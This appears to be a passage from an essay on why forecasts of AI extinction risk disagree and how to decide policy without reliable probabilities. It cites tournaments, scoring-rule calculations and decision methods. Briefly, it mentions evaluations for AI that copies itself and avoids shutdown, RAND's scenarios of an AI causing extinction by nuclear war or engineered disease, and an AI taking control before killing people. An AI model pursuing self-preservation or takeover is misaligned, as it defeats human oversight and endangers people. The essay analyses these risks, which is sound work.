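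The first of these findings also has an innocent explanation, since someone may sincerely think AI is fairly safe now and will be very dangerous later. Ideal reasoners can also continue to disagree widely if they start from different views and the evidence so far fits both, as an AI's good behaviour in tests does. Participants also recalled practical obstacles, including hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply.

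In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave people who disagreed a better chance to persuade each other. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned experts lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public.

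The sceptics may not have known the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some support for this in a survey of 111 AI experts. The least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to share some sub-goals, such as self-preservation. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and only a tenth of those invited took part. Ignorance also doesn't explain the gap that Rosenberg and colleagues studied very well, because their two groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

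The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated, from what participants said they would think in each case, that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

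A deeper difference was in the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned experts gave such arguments more weight, and their starting point was the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

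The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within the next thousand years. So the two groups disagreed much less about whether AI would eventually do great harm than about whether it would do so this century. Some sceptics found their own figures worryingly high.

### How the first questions turned out

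By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
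| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results reflect rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to a single test than to four independent ones. A single test would favour the experts' forecasts by between two and four to one. If the four were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

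The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

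Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, which such rules predict well. The rules are no help with extinction, because "no change" would predict survival every year and be correct until extinction happened.

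The organisers most wanted to know whether the more accurate forecasters had different views on extinction, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This was a weak test, because there were only 38 questions and the best and worst groups in the tournament differed very little in accuracy. Skill might still matter, but the results so far give no reason to prefer either estimate, 3% or 0.38%. The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

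The superforecasters' large errors about AI progress are a reason to discount their 0.38% estimate to the extent that it depended on slow progress. But when they assumed that very capable AI would exist by 2070, their median was still only 1%. Correcting their mistake about speed might therefore raise their estimate, but not to the experts' figure on the same assumption.

### Forecasts of AI since the tournament

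Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts on AI's abilities. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports newer forecasts from the expert panel that gave odds on the Millennium problems. These forecasts use a different definition of AGI, a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as they do. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

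People can easily misread those dates, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They put a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, given the same assumption, which makes 60% overall. Their date for an even chance is therefore in the late 2050s. (The calculation is rough, since it combines the medians of separate questions.)

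The panel had also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Even then, both groups expected progress to be too slow on one question, where they had to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The medians were about three and a half hours, up from one and a half when the survey opened. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR reported a model that had reached three hours and six minutes.

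Other records show the same pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. In November 2025, the forecast on a Metaculus question listed beside isinlor's was that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in December 2059, though only 21 people had answered. The proof came a year after that forecast. The expert panel's LEAP report on mathematics quotes the president of the Clay Institute as saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the Millennium problems.

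These are forecasts of what AI can do, and it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower an estimate of the probability of extinction. Faster progress leaves people less time to learn how to control AI, but AI may also speed up that research. The record is also too short to show whose estimates of AI to trust. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check anyone's calibration.

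### Forecasts over decades

A forecast of extinction by 2100 covers more than seventy years, and there is little evidence about how accurate forecasts are over even a third of that time. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence. In 1988 and 1997, experts estimated how likely countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, or national borders were to change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

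Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but had no advantage at forecasting changes in borders, even over short periods. Accuracy declined as the forecast period grew longer, and it declined faster for borders. The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons depended on a few events. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the lead would have been larger, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

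Specialists knew something useful about whether a government would build a nuclear bomb, even though that depends on politics, alliances and technical knowledge. This is some evidence against the view that nobody can forecast human affairs over decades. But Tetlock and his colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. By 1988, forecasters could also learn from the several countries that had built nuclear weapons and the many others that had decided not to. Forecasters today have no such cases for superintelligence, because nobody has built one yet.

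### What exact percentages add

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that forecasts became consistently less accurate when percentages were rounded to match common verbal categories, including the ones that American intelligence analysts use. Their paper, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. The result held under different scoring rules and didn't depend on extreme probabilities or very short time horizons. It is evidence against the common complaint that a figure like 3% is too exact for a guess and that "very unlikely" would be more honest.

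Small differences between ordinary forecasters' percentages often carry information, and replacing the percentages with words loses some of it. This is evidence against a general ban on precise numbers. But Friedman and colleagues could detect the loss only because they knew how the questions had turned out, so their study doesn't show whether the difference between 0.38% and 3% for extinction is informative.

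Very small probabilities are also hard to test with the usual scores. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 3% when the true probability is 0.38% scores worse by an average of only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, per question. One unlucky forecast on an ordinary question can worsen the forecaster's total score by hundreds of times that amount.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use this difficulty to argue against trusting anyone's forecasting record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They conclude that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of a better score than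 G. They therefore call this sort of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

The numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions in this example. One of them will get an easier set by luck, which affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill. (With the constants that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out, their example requires about two billion and two trillion forecasts.) Tournaments can give everybody the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on questions where the true probability was 1% or more, and only questions with lower probabilities would separate them.

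Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out that case, so the following calculation is new here. Let e be G's minimum of 0.01 and let p be the true probability of an event, where p is below e. Under the logarithmic score:

- If the event happens, G does better by ln(e/p).
- If it doesn't happen, F does better by about e − p.

The first case has probability p, so F's average lead on such a question is about

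(e − p) − p ln(e/p)

On questions where p is above e, the lead is zero. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives a lead of e²/4 per question, with a variance that is also about e²/4. After n questions, F's expected lead is ne²/4, and its standard deviation is e√n/2. F has about a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

ne²/4 = 1.645 × e√n/2

n = 10.8/e² ≈ 108,000

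For the Brier score, the average lead is e³/3 and the variance is e⁴/3, which gives n = 8.1/e², or about 81,000 when e = 0.01. Either way, n is around 10⁵.

Most of those questions are wasted, because only one in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If every question had a probability that low, the number needed would fall to 10.8/e and 8.1/e, or about 1,100 and 800. These figures are approximate because only about five of the events would happen, and the scores would depend heavily on those few. Allowing for this raises the logarithmic figure to about 1,400. Roughly a thousand shared questions about rare events would therefore be enough.

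A large exaggeration is easier to detect. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were the right probability for each event, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The example supports a weaker version of Narayanan and Kapoor's point. A tournament with 172 questions, most of them about ordinary events, can't show who overestimates the chances of rare ones. Such errors are also harder to detect at lower probabilities. It would take about 100,000 questions on events less likely than one in 10,000 to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below that level. Even a perfect record on rare coups and earthquakes wouldn't show whether the skill carried over to extinction.

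Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to exaggerate, because it penalizes an estimate of zero so severely if the event happens. They infer that a forecaster with a range of estimates should state the high end. But she gets the best expected score by stating the average. If she thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.5%. Although this is about fifty times her lower figure, it is her actual probability, so the score hasn't made her exaggerate.

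AI can answer a thousand questions about rare events at little expense, which is more than any human panel could manage. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July 2026 AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on a standard set of questions. Ten professionals still beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a contest that summer, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the gap far too small to be significant. Both comparisons used ordinary questions whose answers soon became known. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions, and human extinction is among the least traditional.

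### Whether agreement is evidence

Combining many forecasts usually improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, because some people's errors cancelled out other people's. But errors cancel only if some forecasts are too high and others too low. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, so averaging their forecasts could not eliminate the error.

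Agreement is also weaker evidence when people have seen the same numbers. One reader of the tournament's report noticed that the background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. That list may have influenced the AI experts' median of 3%. The published results of this tournament would have an even stronger influence on a later one.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi technique, in which participants revised their answers over three rounds. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these estimates are weak evidence about extinction. Saeri and colleagues add that the averages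 "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Experts who converge after seeing one another's answers also no longer provide independent estimates.

Kauk asked 241 language models about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their answers varied much less than those of AI researchers. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among researchers. Answers from newer models varied less than those from older ones, and almost nine in ten answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

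Kauk suspects that the models' apparent consensus comes from repeating published polls. There is some support for this, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate but widened the range of uncertainty around it, which is roughly what one would expect if the models started with a familiar number and then generated reasons to support it.

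The number of answers means very little in such a case. If n equally uncertain estimates have errors with a correlation of r, their average is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Nobody knows the real correlation between the models' errors, but even at 0.1 they would be worth only about ten independent opinions.

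Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13% at the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. Better models might assess the danger more accurately, or they might reproduce more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates persist when developers keep published ones out of the training data. If estimates from models trained that way still clustered around 10%, copying the polls would not explain the clustering, though the models could still have learned the same arguments from the same authors.

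## Making decisions when no probability can be trusted

People who reject every published estimate of the risk still have to decide what to do about AI. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen seems to reason that if nobody can know how dangerous AI is, nobody needs to hold it back, and his advice is to "take the plunge". He writes that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks that debating doom makes people gloomier than they should be, because destruction is much easier to describe than how a complicated society holds together.

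Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude from "we have literally no idea how it could go" that "it'll be fine". Alexander looks for a better version of the argument and tests three candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Nobody has a base rate for starships, so we can't conclude that this one probably won't kill everyone just because hardly anything ever threatens to. The base rate for AI depends, as Freitas-Groff found, on which past cases one counts. Listing a hundred ways the visit could go, only one of them fatal, gives a risk of 1% only if all hundred are equally likely, and adding another hundred non-fatal ones would halve it. Nor does a lack of proof justify putting the chance at zero. Alexander says doctors made that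 mistake early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they reported "no evidence" that the virus spread between people although nobody had yet studied the question. When he wrote this, his own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 33%.

Alexander is right about all three, but he doesn't address the rest of Cowen's argument. Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway and there is no "ongoing stasis" to preserve. If upheaval is coming, he would rather have AI's benefits, including its help with other existential risks, and he doesn't want to wait for China to build it. He also supports research on keeping AI under control and has funded some of it. His argument therefore assumes only that going ahead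 is the better of two uncertain options, not that AI is safe.

However, that comparison relies on Cowen's predictions that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation won't work. If nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, he can't make those predictions either. The total risk could also be substantial even though each specific scenario is unlikely, because many scenarios could end in extinction. A hundred separate routes with a probability of 0.1% each would add up to about 10%.

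### The opposite mistake

Other people argue that the risk is intolerable because we cannot know how large it is. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the warnings now sound to people outside the AI companies as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances until development "can proceed without these risks".

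The best general case for caution comes from the philosopher Huw Price, who argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price suggests one in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten our species.

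But someone who says the risk is unknown can't also use Boeing's one in ten. The comparison also assumes a passenger who refuses to board will be safe at home. A halt to AI might leave people without a tool they need against an engineered pandemic, or give the lead to a country that ignores the agreement. If ignorance of the dangers were enough to forbid building AI, it would also forbid a halt, so it can't justify either policy by itself. Price's principle avoids this problem because it is a way to decide which dangers deserve attention, and it leaves open what to do about them.

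### How precise an estimate has to be

A decision often requires less than an exact probability. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the measure would remove a fifth of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the measure prevents an average loss of

0.2 × 1,000 × p = 200p

It is worth its cost if 200p is more than 1, meaning p is above 0.5%. The decision-maker only needs to know whether p is above this break-even point.

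The 2022 tournament's median forecasts for extinction from AI lead to opposite decisions about the measure. It prevents an average loss of 0.76 at the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is less than it costs, and a loss of 6 at the AI experts' 3%, which makes it well worth its cost. Both groups should accept a similar measure that costs 0.5 and reject one that costs 10, so their disagreement affects the decision only when a measure costs between 0.76 and 6.

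The answer depends just as much on the other numbers. If a unit is $100 billion, the catastrophe in the example costs $100 trillion, about a year of world economic output. Counting eight billion deaths at $1 million each would raise the loss to 80,000 units and lower the break-even point to about 0.006%, far below both medians. The measure might also increase the risk. If it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a fifth and a 40% chance of raising it by a fifth, the average reduction is only 4%, and the break-even point for a loss of 1,000 units rises to 2.5%. If the two chances are equal, the measure isn't worth buying at any probability of catastrophe.

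Some people treat the loss as almost infinite because extinction would also prevent all future lives. With a loss of a trillion units, the measure in the first example is worth taking if the risk is above one in 200 billion, so it hardly matters whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God.

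A huge loss can just as easily count against the measure. If the measure raised the risk of extinction by one in a billion, the average harm would be 1,000 units, a thousand times its cost. The decision would then depend on whether the measure raised or lowered the risk by an amount too small for anyone to detect. If the loss is infinite, the calculation cannot rank policies at all, because every available policy leaves some chance of extinction and so has an infinite expected loss.

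Price answers that this problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny". That is fair if those estimates are roughly right, but the critics reject them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even if the loss is finite, a 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify stopping AI development, so they think it matters a great deal whether the 1% has any basis.

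### Minimising regret

Other methods try to do without the probability. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed one based on regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. His rule, called minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The figures in this table are invented. A halt loses 300 in benefits whether or not AI is dangerous. Safeguards cost 50 and reduce the damage from a dangerous AI from 1,000 to 400.

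| Policy | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Safeguards | 50 | 450 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Halt | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The rule selects safeguards. A more cautious rule based only on the worst loss would select the halt, because the loss from a halt never exceeds 300.

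Now suppose there is a third possibility, in which any delay lets a reckless rival build AI first and cause a catastrophe that going ahead would have avoided. In that case, the loss is 1,050 with safeguards, 1,300 with a halt and zero with going ahead. The largest regrets become 700 for going ahead, 1,050 for safeguards and 1,300 for a halt, so going ahead is now the best choice under the rule.

Minimax regret gives this third possibility full influence, whether it is quite likely or absurd. Somebody has to decide whether to include it in the table, and leaving it out as too far-fetched is a judgment about its probability.

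### Strategies that survive many futures

Uncertainty often leads people to do nothing or to make the long-term outlook worse, as Popper, Lempert and Bankes wrote in *Shaping the Future* (2005). (This is Steven Popper, an American policy analyst.) In a 2003 report for RAND, the three had described a method called robust decision making. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", where analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the world works, how probable different conditions are, or how to value the results. It goes roughly as follows:

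1. The analysts list the actions available now, the uncertainties that nobody controls, the standards for judging outcomes, and the possible relationships between them.
2. A computer combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios. Each scenario pairs one strategy with one guess about how the world works.
3. The analysts look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with its rivals in most of these futures, by the standards of people with different values. It need not be the best in any of them.
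4. They search for futures in which the strategy fails, and revise it. Often they add a rule for changing course when new information arrives.
5. They ask people to invent surprises, test the strategy against those too, and describe the futures in which it would still fail.

Lempert and his colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over a century. They rejected several strategies before settling on one that set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. A similar strategy for AI might tighten testing rules when models show certain dangerous abilities, and relax them after years of reassuring results.

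AI is a harder case for two reasons. First, the computer needs an account of how actions lead to outcomes, and nobody has a tested one for superintelligence. Analysts could include several rival accounts, but all of them might be wrong. Second, people who revise a policy every year can correct a mistake only if they survive it. If an AI could take over within weeks, the strategy would have to include strong precautions from the start.

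The process still depends on judgments of likelihood at the beginning and the end. At the beginning, the analysts decide which futures are plausible enough to include. They also choose how many scenarios of each kind to generate, so a strategy that succeeds in 95% of the scenarios doesn't therefore have a 95% chance of success. At the end, the decision-makers must either pay for protection against the remaining 5% or accept the danger, which the report calls a "wager". It would be hard to accept the danger without thinking those futures unlikely.

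### Describing how extinction could happen

A few people can also do scenario analysis without a simulation. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes an example. He and two colleagues doubted that probability forecasts were much use for policy. In a study published in May 2025, they instead tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

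They concluded that some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Disease was a more plausible threat. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the Earth. A combination of germs could probably be almost 100% lethal, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

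To cause human extinction, an AI would need the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, enough human help to act and stay hidden, and the ability to continue after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks that causing extinction would be immensely difficult, but that it is "not absurd" to say it could happen.

One convincing scenario would refute the team's hypothesis, but the team could not prove it by rejecting scenarios, however many it examined. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, makes the related objection that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. An AI might also take control of the world first, and then take as long as it liked to kill everyone. Taking control requires far less killing. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after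 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

The Rotterdam example shows that conquest can be much easier than extermination, but not that an AI could conquer the world or would want to kill the people it ruled. The Observatory admits that the dispute depends on which scenarios a person finds plausible. Vermeer's policy advice depends on a similar judgment. He rejects shutting AI down because he doesn't think people should give up benefits they care a great deal about to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". That comes close to the fallacy Alexander described, since uncertainty about a catastrophe doesn't make it improbable.

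More detailed scenarios can at least show where protection might help. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate a probability and instead ask what would have to fail at each stage, from the first harmful event, through attempts to intervene, to the survival of scattered groups. They warn that blocking one route lowers the overall risk only if the danger doesn't shift to another.

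A government with a limited budget also has to decide which route to block first. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenarios cannot guide this choice without estimates of their likelihood and harm. It compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are hard to give for AI because developers train a model rather than design its inner workings part by part.

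### Putting a price on invented disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scenarios with the methods of insurance. The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb explodes and scatters radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the instructions give the speed and direction of the wind.

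For AI, one team would write equally detailed stories of catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would then estimate how likely each catastrophe was and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would repeat the process regularly to consider more of the disasters that nobody had imagined before.

A simple version of their model multiplies the yearly frequency of each kind of disaster by its average loss. Suppose the writers describe two disasters that have never happened. The underwriters expect the first once in 1,000 years, with a loss of 50, and the second once in 10,000 years, with a loss of 2,000. The expected loss is 0.05 + 0.2, or 0.25 a year, while an estimate based only on past disasters would be zero.

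Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, since a writer who also had to set the price might leave out stories that seemed too improbable. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. A detailed story lets an underwriter see how many things would have to go wrong, and what might stop them.

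The terrorism exercise supports only half of this proposal, because it required insurers to assume that the bomb had exploded and estimate the losses, not the probability of an attack. Underwriters have no past claims for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they too would be guessing. They would also lack the usual incentive to guess well, because no insurer will have to pay a claim for human extinction. The method looks more promising for smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't eliminate the deepest uncertainty.

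### Choosing by criticism

Vaden Masrani thinks people can make decisions without assigning probabilities. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he recommends inventing several possible actions, criticising each as severely as possible, and repeating both steps for as long as the decision deserves. The person then chooses the action that best survives the criticism. An expected-value calculation counts as one form of criticism. Masrani thinks it works well when the options and outcomes are clear and people can repeat the trial many times, as in Go.

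This method encourages people to look for new options. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested going part-time or taking leave instead of comparing quitting with staying. People debating whether to ban AI or go ahead could likewise look for a third policy, such as letting a company train a larger model only after outsiders have tested its last one.

It is less clear that criticism can replace judgments of probability. Alexander imagines a president who learns that an alien craft is about to land and puts the military on alert, but not the banana plantations. Alexander takes this to mean that the president thinks an attack more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani answers that the president has merely criticised the banana plan, on the grounds that it "won't accomplish anything". But alerting the plantations would accomplish a great deal if the aliens wanted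 bananas, so the criticism is good only because they probably don't.

The problem is worse when people have to rank several real dangers. Suppose a government can afford only one of three projects: telescopes to find asteroids, factories for vaccines, or research on controlling AI. All three could help, but to judge whether the money would save more lives elsewhere, the government has to compare how likely the dangers are.

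Masrani's own verdicts on AI show the difficulty. In this essay he says that he first decided to do nothing about the risk, but that criticism from Yudkowsky, Alexander and others changed his mind. He calls devoting time and resources to the problem the most defensible decision. Yet in his debate with Liron Shapira, he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture. He may have had good reasons both times, but it is hard to tell how much the two verdicts differ without some measure of how likely he thought the danger was.

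### Who has to justify a policy

Governments face a further problem because they can force people to obey. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would mostly harm the companies and users who benefit from these models, and the government would owe them a better explanation than an expert's unexplained estimate that the probability of extinction is 10%.

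Some analysts prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Measures that make society more resilient often meet both conditions. For example, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* discusses emergency plans for cases in which people lose control of an autonomous AI. Such plans could also help after an ordinary software failure that disrupted essential services. In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases, all of which would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless.

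These policies are easy to defend but may not be enough. An emergency plan is useful only if people have some warning and can still act. One reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. In the earlier example, a measure that cost 10 would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5%. It would fail their test, although it would prevent an average loss of 60 if the risk were 30%.

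The philosopher Carissa Véliz distrusts predictions because of what people use them for. In a podcast about her new book, *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she says that public predictions are usually "power plays in disguise". A technology executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything wants people to believe it and buy his product. Some predictions also make themselves true. If most employers screen applicants with similar software, someone it rejects won't find a job, and the rejection will seem correct. Véliz thinks people use existential threats as a "Trump card" to justify dangerous policies, such as total surveillance. She says "the infinite always wins" once people compare present harms with an infinite future.

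This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a forecast, but a forecast that serves somebody's interests can still be true. Companies also gain from telling people that AI is safe. Most people who warn of extinction hope to be proved wrong, unlike an executive predicting high sales. Véliz cites an example from Hannah Arendt that fits these warnings well. If a murderer predicts that his victim will be dead tomorrow, the right response is to rescue the victim.

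Preparing for the future requires judging which dangers are more likely, because nobody can prepare for everything. A city that builds flood walls instead of volcano shelters has judged that floods are more likely. Véliz advises people to prepare for the future rather than predict it, but she also predicts that AI much smarter than people is "very far away".

Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much harm. He compares the case with the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that freezing weather could make the seals on its boosters fail. NASA officials objected, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven people died. No large trials had been run from which to calculate the risk. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while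 its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough estimate was far better. Price admits that the engineers had an advantage over today's AI experts, since they had designed the system they were worried about.

Price treats doing nothing as one option among others, so it needs a justification too. A government that allows companies to build superintelligence exposes everyone to the consequences, including people who reasonably reject the belief that it will be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects people from state coercion, but it doesn't justify making these people accept the risk.

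Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions demand different amounts of evidence depending on which mistake is worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent, while an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a restriction on AI like a conviction, and Price treats a warning about AI like chest pain. The two views are partly compatible, because chest pain alone can justify a quick test but not surgery. Similarly, weak evidence of danger could justify requiring companies to test their models and report the results, while a halt would require much stronger evidence. But this approach works only if the stronger evidence arrives before the catastrophe. A government that waits for it should be able to explain why it expects a warning in time.
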